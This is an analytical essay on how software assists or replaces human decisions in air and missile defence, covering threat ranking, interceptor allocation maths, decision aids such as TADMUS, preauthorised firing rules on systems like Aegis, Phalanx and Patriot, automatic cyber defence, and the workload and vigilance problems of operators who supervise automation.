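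Next the software proposes an identity. Older aids compare each measurement with a typical range. In an example from Hutchins and colleagues, the ship picks up a radar called Cyrano IV, which the display links to the F-1 aircraft and its Exocet anti-ship missile. Newer software learns from examples. *От ПВО до deepstrikes*, an article in the Ukrainian magazine Фокус, describes models trained on camera and heat images from attacks by Shaheds, the Iranian-designed drones that Russia uses. One model learns to tell a Shahed from a Ukrainian drone or a bird, and another to recognise the type of target.

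The third function is ranking threats. A missile 30 km away flying at 300 metres per second arrives in 100 seconds, while a drone 10 km away flying at 50 metres per second takes 200 seconds, so the missile is more urgent even though it is farther away. Software can keep a ranking by arrival time up to date for every tracked object. But if the missile is heading for empty ground and the drone for a fuel depot, arrival time is a poor guide to which one matters more.

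### Matching interceptors to targets

The crew then has to divide its interceptors among the targets, which researchers call the weapon-target assignment problem. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives a simple version for one type of interceptor. The aim is to choose the numbers that minimise

sum over all targets of V × (1 − p)^n

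Here V is the value at risk from a target, p is the chance that one interceptor destroys it, and n is the number of interceptors assigned to it. If the shots are independent, (1 − p)^n is the chance that they all miss, so each term is the expected loss from one target.

Suppose a base has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success, and faces two threats worth 10 and 4.

| Interceptors at the larger and smaller threat | Expected loss | Chance of stopping both |
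|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 4.27 | 0% |
| 2 and 1 | 2.10 | 64% |
| 1 and 2 | 3.36 | 64% |
| 0 and 3 | 10.11 | 0% |

The 2–1 split is best because each extra interceptor fired at the same target reduces the expected loss by less. Against the larger threat, the first interceptor reduces it by 7, the second by 2.1 and the third by only 0.63. Against the smaller threat, the first reduces it by 2.8 and the second by 0.84. The three largest reductions are 7, 2.8 and 2.1, so two interceptors go to the larger threat and one to the smaller.

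A person could work this out on paper, but not for a large raid. Twenty interceptors with different chances against ten targets can be assigned in 10^20 ways, even if every interceptor must be used. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. But *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports exact solutions in seconds to problems that used to take hours. Its method can handle 10,000 targets and weapons on a laptop.

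People still have to supply V, because no sensor measures how much a hospital matters compared with a radar. Sometimes a rough value is enough. With three interceptors, the 2–1 split remains best as long as the smaller threat is worth between 0.9 and 10. With only two, both should go to the larger threat if the smaller one is worth less than 3, and one should go to each if it is worth more. A commander's values therefore matter more when interceptors are scarce. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) quotes Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which sells counter-drone weapons, who argues that officers on the ground worry less about the cost of interceptors than about running out.

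People also choose the goal. If the commander wants the best chance of stopping both threats, the 2–1 and 1–2 splits are equally good. Norkin also considers requiring a minimum chance of destroying a particular target. Suppose the commander demands a 95% chance of destroying the larger threat. Two interceptors give 91%, so all three have to be fired at it, and the expected loss rises from 2.1 to 4.27. The demand may be right if the larger threat is heading for a chemical plant, but the commander ought to see how much it raises the expected loss.

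Time also affects how many interceptors a battery uses. Norkin notes that a battery can fire one interceptor at a time and stop after a hit. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, a limit of two shots gives a 91% chance of success whether the battery fires them together or in turn, but firing in turn uses 1.3 interceptors on average instead of 2.

The basic formula treats every target as an enemy and includes no penalty for destroying an airliner, so even an optimal solution can send two interceptors at one. Someone has to identify each target first, or at least set the penalty the software applies to that mistake.

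### TADMUS, an early decision aid

The fifth function is proposing courses of action, which may include a radio warning or jamming as well as a missile. The US Air Force has recently tested software for this in its DASH trials, but the idea goes back to the US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. The Navy began it after the Vincennes shot down the airliner in 1988 and a congressional investigation suggested that emotional stress may have contributed to the mistake.

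TADMUS researchers built a prototype for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer. They wanted it to present existing data clearly and leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. Officers who tried early versions had asked to see the raw data before deciding to engage, so the prototype could show it for any track. Hutchins and colleagues describe six displays:

- Track summary: the aircraft's position, course, speed and height, with the software's assessment of whether it was a threat.
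- Track history: a plot of how the aircraft's height and range had changed, with the reach of its likely weapons and the ship's own.
- Response manager: bars showing the earliest and latest point at which each planned action would work, and a pointer for the aircraft's current range.
- Basis for assessment: the evidence for and against the software's assessment, and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it.
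- Comparison to normal values: coloured squares showing which measurements fitted a typical threat, which did not and which were unknown.
- Priority list and alerts: the tracks that needed attention, in order, with the next action for each.

Most of these are "status" displays, which show the situation and the reasons for an assessment, whereas a "command" display only tells the user what to do. Andre and Wickens, cited by Hutchins and colleagues, found that people understood a system's state more accurately with a status display. Users of a command display must infer the reason from the instruction. The response manager combined the two types. Each bar named an action, and the pointer showed why it was time to take it.

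Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight expert Navy teams in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with the prototype and two without, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many aircraft, little time and several tracks whose intentions were unclear.

With the prototype, the teams identified more of the critical aircraft, as chosen by five independent experts, at the early and middle checks. There was no difference at the late check, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft were obvious by then. The teams were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats when using the prototype. They talked less and spent a smaller share of their talk asking each other to repeat or correct speeds, heights and radar signals. The officers were looking at the prototype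 in 66% of the researchers' once-a-minute observations and rated its usefulness 5.97 out of 7.

These results support the idea that software can take over memory work and leave officers better informed. They are weaker evidence about mistaken engagements. Officers thought the basis-for-assessment display would help them avoid firing on friendly and neutral aircraft, but the published results don't count such mistakes. The people who built the prototype also ran the trial, and they could not measure what each display contributed. The number of warnings to aircraft didn't change, which is hard to interpret because holding back a warning can be an omission or sensible restraint.

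The officers mostly used the quick displays at the top of the screen, so they made less use of the one that set out the evidence against an assessment. Few liked the comparison to normal values, even though it supported the kind of pattern matching that officers rely on most, and the researchers dropped it from the next version. Officers also asked to be able to override the software's priorities and threat assessments.

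### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Armed forces now use software for most of these functions, although there is little public evidence of how well it works. One of the more detailed accounts concerns Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, which came under repeated drone and missile attack during the Iran war. According to NDTV, five people with knowledge of the matter said US forces had recently introduced Sky Map, a Ukrainian command platform. Ukrainian officials came to train the Americans.

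Sky Map combines data from radars and other sensors to detect drones, and Ukraine's military uses it widely to launch interceptor drones against them. The base also used Forward Area Air Defence, an American platform from the 1990s that supplies tracking data. The accounts from unnamed sources are good evidence that both platforms were in use, but little evidence of how often either system's tracks were right. An attack on 27 March destroyed a radar aircraft at the base, and an interceptor drone went out of control and crashed into a toilet block during a later test.

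The makers are more confident. Northrop Grumman calls Forward Area Air Defence "consistently dependable". RTX, which makes the Coyote interceptor used at the base, says Coyote has defeated hundreds of aerial threats in combat. Neither statement gives a failure rate or the number of times the equipment picked the wrong target.

Israel also used AI in the same war to recommend public alerts. Ynetnews's *The bots struck at dawn* describes a system with records of about 60,000 missile and drone flight paths. During launches, it recommends to the Home Front Command which alert to issue, to whom and when. By Ynetnews's account, alerts came earlier than in the previous war with Iran, and the predicted impact areas were far more precise. This has the form of AI-assisted command, but the decision is easier than a decision to fire because a false alert, though disruptive and occasionally dangerous,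 does far less harm than shooting down an airliner.

In Ukraine, it is particularly easy to mistake planned systems for ones already in use. In January 2026 the government signed an agreement with Palantir, an American software company, to set up a "Dataroom" where developers train models on battlefield data. UNN's *Ukraine to deploy new AI-powered anti-aircraft missile systems*, which relays a Washington Post article, reported that Ukraine could have the basis for a nationwide autonomous air defence within six months if the plan worked.

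The defence minister said that by May more than 100 companies were training over 80 models to detect and intercept aerial targets (LB.ua, *Україна спільно з компанією Palantir створила систему детального аналізу повітряних атак*, 2026). He also said that a system for analysing Russian air attacks in detail already existed. His ministry set the demanding goals of identifying every aerial target and intercepting at least 95% of hostile ones. The ministry counted about 27,000 Shahed-type attack drones over the winter. Intercepting 95% of them would still have let about 1,350 through.

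Other tools were at an earlier stage. By October, software that forecasts Russian drone attacks from past data and weather had been tested on real data and was ready for the army to connect, according to *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks from past data* (Vivdych, 2026). A second tool, which ranks artillery plans, was in trials. Фокус reports that the Dataroom also includes a model that decides whether to use a weapon. The same software could probably serve AI-assisted command or preauthorised defence, depending on whether a person has to approve the shot.

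Companies promise still more. The National's *UAE's defenseAI pledges 'unified operational picture' on the battlefield* (2026) covers a newly launched firm in the United Arab Emirates. A single picture would be useful to a crew that now watches several screens, but a launch pledge is not evidence from combat. Hiatt of Epirus goes further and expects people to start inside the decision loop and end up outside it, which would make AI-assisted command a temporary stage.

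### When approval becomes a formality

The main objection is that the person may formally make the decision but in practice approve whatever the software proposes. A contributor to The Cipher Brief warns that tired analysts and commanders may "rubber-stamp" recommendations they have no real means of checking. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it, makes this worse.

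An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks applies the objection to American strikes on Iran. A thousand strikes in 24 hours would leave about 86 seconds for each decision if one team made them in turn. Ten teams working side by side would have over 14 minutes for each. Air defence has less room to divide or delay decisions, because a ship usually has one captain and the time available depends on the incoming missiles.

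The War on the Rocks article also describes a "triage trap", in which software filters the options a commander sees. An officer with time to study a recommendation carefully may still never learn that the system had ranked a more dangerous track fifteenth. The officer could check the reasons for the recommendation, but that takes time, possibly as much as the software saved.

Supporters of AI-assisted command reply that these are design faults. One remedy is to show the evidence against a recommendation, as the basis-for-assessment display did. If the software labels a fast, silent aircraft a threat, the screen could also show that the aircraft is climbing inside an airline corridor, and that the label depends on an assumption that it carries a weapon. The officer would then have something specific to check. But the software can list only the information it holds, so if nobody has loaded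 the flight schedule, the late airliner won't appear among the evidence.

The War on the Rocks article suggests a more ambitious version, in which a second AI system continuously challenges the first one's recommendations. The second system could find objections faster than a person could. But if both were trained on the same data, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

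Designers can also display uncertainty. A bare "hostile" label looks the same whether the software puts the chance at 60% or 95%, but an officer might want to wait in the first case and fire in the second. Hutchins and colleagues cite an experiment in which Army intelligence analysts showed less confirmation bias when their displays made clear how uncertain the enemy's positions were. But the percentages have to be accurate, so that about nine in ten of the tracks rated at 90% turn out to be hostile. If a model was trained on last winter's drones, its percentages may become inaccurate once the enemy changes the design.

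A third remedy is to have the officer enter a provisional identity from the sensor data before the software shows its own. Suppose each of them is wrong about 10% of tracks, and their mistakes are independent. If the officer accepts the software's answer, 10% of the identities are wrong. If the officer answers first, both are wrong about only 1% of tracks. They disagree about another 18%, and the crew knows to check those again.

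In practice, the officer and the software would make more of the same mistakes than this, because they rely on some of the same sensors. The officer also has to spend time on every track, including the easy ones, so this remedy suits a lone aircraft better than a large raid or a very fast missile.

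## The case for authorising fire in advance

The fastest missiles leave nobody time to approve a recommendation, however well the software presents it. In the worked example of a ship, a sea-skimming missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second left about 2 seconds to decide, while a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds. Supporters of preauthorised defence conclude that people can exercise their judgment only before such an attack.

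The US Navy reached a similar view through experience. In CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a Washington think-tank event, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan traces the Aegis combat system to the threat of Soviet ships and bombers launching many anti-ship missiles at a carrier group almost simultaneously. The Navy had learned from live-fire failures, particularly in the 1960s, that its weapons could not cope. Task & Purpose reports that the destroyer USS Carney later had only seconds to respond to ballistic missiles fired from Yemen. Its captain said he therefore needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers, watch teams and systems. This is good evidence that a captain must delegate, though he was delegating to people as well as machines.

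John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot over more than 35 years, offers more persuasive support because he warned against relying on its automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part directly. After two accidents in Iraq in 2003, the US Air Force made Patriot units get specific authorisation for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that there was often too little time for this against ballistic missiles, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

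Supporters also think a rule written calmly can be better than a frightened crew's guess. Officers writing a rule in harbour can consult pilots and lawyers, look up how fast airliners fly and test the rule on old radar recordings. A rule also applies the same standard, good or bad, on every watch, whereas Calfee and Rowe's specialists thought a cautious officer might take three times as long to decide as an aggressive one.

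### Who sets the conditions and who can stop the shot

Aegis gives a ship's officers the most say over the conditions. The system can control weapons automatically or under human direction, according to The Defense Post's *Inside Aegis*. In the ordinary sequence NAVSEA describes, operators select a weapon and the system calculates the timing and the intercept point. For automatic responses, the crew enters doctrine statements like the sample from the Ship Self-Defense System. A Navy specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires the manuals to explain how manually entered doctrine adjusts and selects the system's automated reactions. The officers can change the doctrine when the ship moves to a different area.

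Phalanx, the gun that serves as a last layer of defence on many warships, leaves the crew less to decide. Kunstmann (2025) explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the Navy wanted automated responses faster than human reactions. The gun has its own radar and does everything from searching for targets to checking whether it has destroyed them. The crew selects automatic or manual mode from a control panel. In automatic mode, the computer determines which tracks are threats and fires. In manual mode, the computer recommends firing and an operator fires. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a training text, adds that an operator can use a manual override to disengage a target. It also lists high-speed, low-level aircraft among the targets the gun engages automatically, so automatic fire is not limited to missiles.

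Once Patriot's crew has switched to automatic mode, an operator can still halt an engagement before launch or abort the missile in flight. But Hawley complains that the mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the process that leads to a launch.

Vehicle protection systems leave even less time. Trophy, an Israeli system for tanks and other armoured vehicles, uses radar to detect an incoming rocket or missile and fires a burst of metal at it. A rocket fired from 150 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in half a second. The designers therefore have to build in the conditions for firing, chiefly whether the object is going to hit the vehicle, and the crew mainly decides whether to have the system on. The crew may have good reason to switch it off when soldiers are walking beside the vehicle. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon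 Systems* (2017) treats these "active protection systems" separately from air defence systems such as Phalanx and Patriot.

In automatic mode, these systems come close to meeting the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* quotes that definition as a weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

### A simplified rule and three aircraft

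Suppose a warship's officers write a rule that fires an interceptor at any track that meets five conditions:

- Area: it is within 25 km of the ship.
- Speed: it is flying at 250 metres per second or more.
- Height: it is below 500 metres.
- Course: it will pass within 1 km of the ship.
- Identification: it has given no valid reply to the military friend-or-foe query.

The numbers are invented, but real doctrine applies the same kinds of tests. Now an anti-ship missile, an airliner and a damaged friendly jet approach. The jet's transponder and radio have failed, and its pilot is flying low towards an aircraft carrier just behind the ship.

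| Condition | Anti-ship missile | Airliner | Damaged friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 25 km | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 250 m/s or more | Yes, 300 m/s | Yes, 250 m/s | Yes, 260 m/s |
| Below 500 m | Yes, 5 m | No, 10,000 m | Yes, 200 m |
| Passing within 1 km | Yes | Yes, directly overhead | Yes |
| No valid military reply | Yes | Yes, its transponder is civilian | Yes, its transponder is broken |
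| Result | Fires | Does not fire | Fires |

The rule gives the right result in two of the three cases but kills the friendly pilot. The airliner is also less safe than the result suggests, because only the height condition prevents a shot. If the radar's height reading is badly wrong, or the software attaches the airliner's echoes to a lower track, the system will fire.

Raising the minimum speed to 280 metres per second would help, because the airliner would then fail two conditions and the damaged jet one, while the 300-metre-per-second missile would still meet all five. But the rule would no longer authorise fire at a missile flying at 270 metres per second, and it would still authorise fire at a friendly pilot flying home at 290. Tightening any condition lowers the risk of shooting down the wrong aircraft but raises the risk of letting a missile through, and the officers have to set the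 numbers without knowing which aircraft will come.

They could also have the system wait after a track meets the conditions. It would hold fire until the last moment at which an interceptor could still hit the target 5 km from the ship, and fire only if nobody had blocked the shot. In this example, the crew would get the most time for the damaged jet, the track that most needs a person's attention. At a height of 200 metres, the jet comes over the radar horizon about 77 km away. With the tracking, launch and interceptor times used earlier, the crew would have just over four minutes to work out what it was, compared with 55 seconds for the missile flying at 300 metres per second and 2 seconds for one flying at 1,000 metres per second.

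Waiting until the last moment to fire has drawbacks, though. It leaves no time for a second interceptor if the first one misses. A jet that appears from behind an island gives the crew much less than four minutes. And if the crew is busy with something else and doesn't intervene, the system fires at their own pilot.

### Testing a rule before relying on it

A rule has a clear advantage over a crew's snap decision because officers can test it repeatedly before it can hurt anyone. According to *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons, an Aegis ship arriving in a new area operates for some time with its radar on and its doctrine, or preset firing rules, enabled but its weapons deactivated. This lets sailors see how the doctrine responds to local conditions. If the doctrine would have made the ship fire at a scheduled passenger flight, they can change it before they turn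 the weapons back on.

Such a test provides stronger evidence when it covers more aircraft. Suppose the ship records n harmless tracks and the rule would not have fired at any of them. If q is the true chance that the rule fires at a harmless track, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^n, which is 5% when q is roughly 3/n. So after 3,000 harmless tracks without a mistake, the officers can be 95% confident that the rule would fire at fewer than one in 1,000 similar tracks. If two aircraft pass each hour, collecting 3,000 tracks takes about two months.

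The word "similar" is important here because, as *Army of None* points out, a test with the weapons off shows only how doctrine performs in peacetime. In wartime, friendly jets come home damaged, airliners divert and radar operators deal with jamming. Two months of quiet traffic may include no aircraft like the one in the example. The officers should add such cases in a simulator, but they can add only the ones they think of.

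### Conditions that make automatic fire safer

The history of Patriot's automatic mode shows that the setting can matter more than the rule itself. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's engagement logic came from Safeguard, an American system briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person authorised Safeguard to engage, its computer mostly controlled the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable because the system was meant for the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Patriot operates lower down, where the air is more cluttered and tracks are easier to misidentify. Hawley's early studies suggested that the logic was too "brittle" for ordinary air threats, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

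A distinctive target makes the rule easier to write. Few harmless objects fly like a ballistic missile, and none flies just above the sea at three times the speed of sound. It also helps if few civilians are nearby. Phalanx can fire 75 rounds a second, and at sea the rounds that miss generally fall in the water. The Navy has also adapted Phalanx to defend land bases against rockets and mortar shells, where stray rounds could fall on a town unless they self-destruct first.

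Keeping the area small and the activation short reduces the number of harmless aircraft to which the rule is applied. For the rule that passed the test with 3,000 tracks, the worst error rate consistent with that result is one mistake per 1,000 harmless aircraft. At that rate, if two harmless aircraft pass each hour and the ship leaves automatic fire on for a month, the rule is applied to 1,440 of them, and the chance of at least one wrongful shot is 76%. If the captain switches it on for 20 minutes during an attack, the chance is about 1 in 1,500. Halving the radius of the area would roughly halve the number of aircraft that cross it. The short activation is probably riskier than this calculation suggests, because aircraft are more likely to behave oddly during an attack, but it is still much less risky than leaving automatic fire on for a month.

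However, the captain has to know when to switch the system on. The naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island says that the frigate Stark had its Phalanx in standby mode. A personal blog is weak evidence for that detail, but the problem is real. Switching the system on for short periods works best when intelligence or an earlier attack gives warning, and it offers no protection against a surprise attack.

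These limits can also loosen over time. The Navy designed Phalanx to stop anti-ship missiles, but later versions can also engage small boats and slow or hovering aircraft such as helicopters. These additions are useful, but fishermen use small boats too, and it would be a mistake to trust automatic fire against boats because it works against missiles. Bode and Watts accept that armed forces use air defence systems within controlled settings and environments, but they object that this use has made a reduced role for people seem normal and that the remaining job is minimal but "impossibly complex". Their objection applies more to a Patriot battery left in automatic mode among friendly aircraft than to a Phalanx gun left on for 20 minutes in the open ocean.

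### USS Gravely, January 2024

At about 11.30 p.m. local time on 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the American destroyer Gravely shot it down. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the region, reported no injuries or damage and did not name the weapon Gravely used. A senior defence official later confirmed that Gravely had used its Phalanx after the missile came within a nautical mile of the ship, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, writes that this was the first use of Phalanx in the conflict.

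*US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) reports that Houthi cruise missiles may fly at around 1,100 km/h. At that speed, a missile covers a nautical mile in about 6 seconds. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* quotes a CNN report that earlier interceptions had taken place at eight miles or more. That distance would have left more than 40 seconds before impact.

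The interception shows why a ship needs a last layer of defence that reacts quickly. If an operator in manual mode takes 3 seconds to respond to the gun's recommendation, a missile at that speed flies another 900 metres, half the distance that remained. But the officials quoted at the time did not say whether the gun was in automatic or manual mode, so this is not a proven success for preauthorised fire.

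It is also unclear why the missile got so close. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told Military Times that it may have flown low enough to escape detection until it was well inside the range of the ship's longer-range missiles. He also suggested that the ship might have fired its five-inch gun and missed. Crews normally have time to decide manually how to respond to a missile at this speed, even with a fairly short radar horizon, so Gravely's crew may have identified it and ordered an earlier shot that failed. In that case, the automatic layer would have backed up a human decision, which is easier to defend than replacing one. Van Tol added that the Houthi weapons did not appear to be very high-performance, and most attacks involved only one or two targets, so Gravely's experience is little guide to how automatic fire would perform in a saturation attack.

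CENTCOM did not specify whether the missile was aimed at Gravely (The Maritime Executive, *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer*, 2024). The target matters for anyone writing a rule because, under U.S. Air Force doctrine, self-defence is a right inherent in all rules of engagement but may or may not extend to defending others. Under the example rule, the ship would not fire automatically at a missile on course to pass 2 km away and hit a tanker. Widening the course condition would protect the tanker, but more harmless aircraft would then meet the condition.

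### Cases the rule did not foresee

Supporters of preauthorised defence argue that it can work even though no rule can foresee every case, because very fast missiles present few ambiguous ones. They say an extra minute of thought about a supersonic sea-skimming missile would rarely change the decision, so little is lost by giving it up.

This reply is convincing when the radar has correctly measured the speed and height of a real object, but less convincing when the track itself is wrong. In the 2003 accidents, Patriot's software classified a British jet as a missile in one case and reported a ballistic missile that did not exist in the other, and both tracks appeared to be clear threats. The rule uses only the track, so an earlier error can make a friendly aircraft look like an unambiguous enemy. Checking with a second sensor of a different type helps, if there is time and that sensor can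 detect the target.

The reply also fails for slower targets, because a cruise missile at 260 metres per second flies as fast as a jet, and an attack drone at 50 metres per second flies as fast as a light aircraft. Unforeseen cases under a rule are most likely with these targets, but the crew also usually has time to think if the radar detects them far enough away and there aren't too many. A large drone raid is the hard case because the crew can't examine every drone, even though each one is slow.

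Enemies look for the cases that a rule misses. *Army of None* warns that once they find a weakness, they can exploit it until a person notices and changes the system or the way it is used. An enemy who learns that a ship fires only at missiles flying at 280 metres per second or faster can send missiles at 270. One who wants to empty the ship's launchers can send cheap decoys that meet all five conditions for firing. The officers want the rule to be predictable, but this also helps an enemy who works it out. Keeping the rule secret and changing its settings both help, although a changed rule needs testing again.

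Designers can add conditions to cover more cases, such as an exception for aircraft flying an agreed route home. Each addition makes the system more capable but also makes it harder for users to predict how the rules will interact. Software that learns from examples instead of following written rules is also hard to predict. *Army of None* describes experiments in which image-recognition networks identified meaningless patterns as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. Newer networks may be harder to fool, but a commander who authorises fire in advance needs to know beforehand how a system will fail. That favours short rules based on physical measurements, at least where the targets are distinctive enough for them to work.

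### Automatic cyber defence

Supporters of automatic cyber defence make a similar argument about time. A contributor to The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The tracker projected an hour for later in 2026 and a minute by 2028. AI tools can now find flaws and propose repairs, but they commonly send each repair to a person for review. The contributor argues that if an attacker's software can exploit the flaw in minutes, this review may ensure that the defender loses.

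The numbers only partly support this. They measure how soon anyone exploits a flaw, and most organisations will not be the first target. An average of a day still leaves time for a person to check a repair, so the argument for removing that person depends heavily on the projections. The argument is stronger for an attack already under way, when software can disconnect an infected computer before the attacker reaches the next one. As in air defence, people can set the conditions beforehand, such as disconnecting any computer that starts encrypting thousands of files.

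The main difference is what a mistake costs. Let p be the chance that an alarm is genuine, L the loss from ignoring a real attack and C the cost of responding to a false one. Responding is better on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C/(C + L)

If wrongly disconnecting an office laptop wastes an hour of work and ignoring a real break-in loses 50 hours, the software should disconnect the laptop whenever the chance of an attack is above about 2%. If shooting down an airliner is three times as bad as letting a missile hit the ship, a crew should be at least 75% sure that the target is a missile before firing. A technician can also reconnect the laptop, but a crew can correct a mistaken launch only by aborting its own missile before it hits.

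Some cyber responses carry greater risks. Disconnecting a hospital's computers could delay treatment, and a faulty automatic repair could shut down a factory. An attacker who knows what triggers a response might also set it off deliberately to cause such damage. The Cipher Brief's contributor says only that cyber effects do not directly endanger lives on the same scale as physical strikes. A sensible rule would therefore allow the system to disconnect an office laptop at once but require a person's approval before it acts on machines that keep patients alive.

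## What each arrangement does to the operator's workload

Supporters of AI assistance expect it to free the crew to think, while supporters of preauthorised defence expect it to spare the crew decisions that nobody could make in time. Whether either reduces the operator's workload depends on the number of tracks and the kind of work the machine leaves for people.

### A queue of tracks

Suppose tracks reach one operator at random, at an average rate of a per minute, and the operator can clear m per minute on average. The mean time between a track's arrival and the operator's decision is then

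time = 1/(m − a)

An operator who takes 10 seconds per decision can clear six tracks a minute. If three tracks arrive each minute, each takes an average of 20 seconds from arrival to decision, half of it waiting. If five arrive, the average rises to 60 seconds, which is longer than the 55-second decision window for the slower missile in the ship example. The waits are this long even though the operator is idle for a sixth of the time, because some tracks happen to arrive close together.

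If AI cuts a decision to 4 seconds, the operator can clear 15 tracks a minute. When five tracks arrive each minute, the mean time to clear one, including any wait, is only 6 seconds. But if 14 arrive each minute, the mean time goes back up to 60 seconds.

| Time per decision | Tracks per minute | Mean time for each track | Share taking over 55 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3 | 20 s | 6% |
| 10 s | 5 | 60 s | 40% |
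| 4 s | 5 | 6 s | 0.01% |
| 4 s | 14 | 60 s | 40% |

The formula assumes that tracks arrive independently, that the operator takes them in order, and that the attack lasts long enough for the queue to settle. It also assumes that decision times vary a lot, with many short ones and a few long ones. If every decision took exactly 10 seconds and five tracks arrived a minute, each track would take 35 seconds, including waiting time, instead of 60. Ten seconds is plausible for routine cases. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) found that people took 9 to 15 seconds to classify an object on a simulated radar screen by following a decision tree.

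A competent attacker will time its missiles rather than send them at random intervals. If they all arrive together, an operator with 55 seconds to respond can make five decisions at 10 seconds each, or 13 with AI assistance at 4 seconds each. AI assistance therefore more than doubles the operator's capacity, but a larger attack can still exceed it.

More alerts from the machine can also cancel the reduction in the operator's workload. If a more sensitive system adds nine harmless objects a minute to five real threats, the operator is back to 14 tracks a minute. Cybersecurity teams already have this problem. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) cite an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or about three a minute, from the security company Vectra AI. The teams reported that 83% were false.

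Assistance may not shorten the decision. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. If checking adds 2 seconds to a 10-second decision, the operator can clear five tracks a minute instead of six. The mean time to a decision, including the wait in the queue, then doubles from 30 seconds to 60 when four tracks arrive a minute, and the queue keeps growing when five do.

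A second operator also raises capacity. With five tracks arriving a minute, each takes about 12 seconds without AI if either operator can take the next track and decide alone. That is slower than the 6 seconds for one operator with AI, but much faster than the 60 seconds for one operator without it. On a ship where only one officer may order fire, though, the second person can help with identification but not with the final decision.

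### From deciding to watching

When fire is authorised in advance, engagements don't queue for the operator's permission. The operator instead supervises the system for long periods and can veto its fire, but rarely intervenes.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A common remedy is to make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

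A supervisor might rarely see a shot that needs stopping. If the tested firing rule in the earlier example fires wrongly at one harmless aircraft in 1,000, and two harmless aircraft pass each hour, it makes a mistake about once every 500 hours. A supervisor on watch eight hours a day would wait about two months on average to see one.

Hawley recalls that after Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre, asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says the panic came from crews rushing to work out what was happening after long periods in which the machine had handled everything.

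Two decades earlier, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had explained why this happens. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers often saw the operator as unreliable and automated whatever they could. This left the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, which tended to be the hardest.

When a machine handles the easy tracks, the number left to the operator can fall much faster than the work. Suppose that out of every six tracks, five are easy and take the operator 5 seconds each, and one is hard, perhaps a damaged friendly jet that looks like a missile, and takes 35 seconds. If the machine takes the easy ones, the operator handles 83% fewer tracks but spends only 42% less time deciding.

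The operator also loses the practice that easy cases provided. Bainbridge argues that someone who takes over from a machine needs to be more skilled than usual, since something has probably gone wrong already. But an experienced operator may have lost that skill after years of monitoring. The operator also lacks a feel for the current situation. In manually controlled plants, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one, but a supervisor with seconds to act doesn't have time.

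A supervisor also can't verify each of the computer's decisions in real time, because designers install it to apply the rules faster and to more measurements than a person can. Bainbridge calls this kind of checking "an impossible task". The supervisor can still usefully ask whether the result looks acceptable. For example, an officer doesn't need to repeat the radar calculations to know that a friendly pilot has just called on the radio.

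Bainbridge considers a reliable automatic response necessary for failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers can't make one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the plant. A warship under attack cannot avoid the risk, but its captain can keep it further from the enemy's launchers or leave automatic fire off until an attack is likely.

### Training supervisors

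A more automated system still needs a skilled crew. According to Hawley, the Army reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War, when it had come to trust the system's automatic mode. He argues that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if somebody is sitting at the controls.

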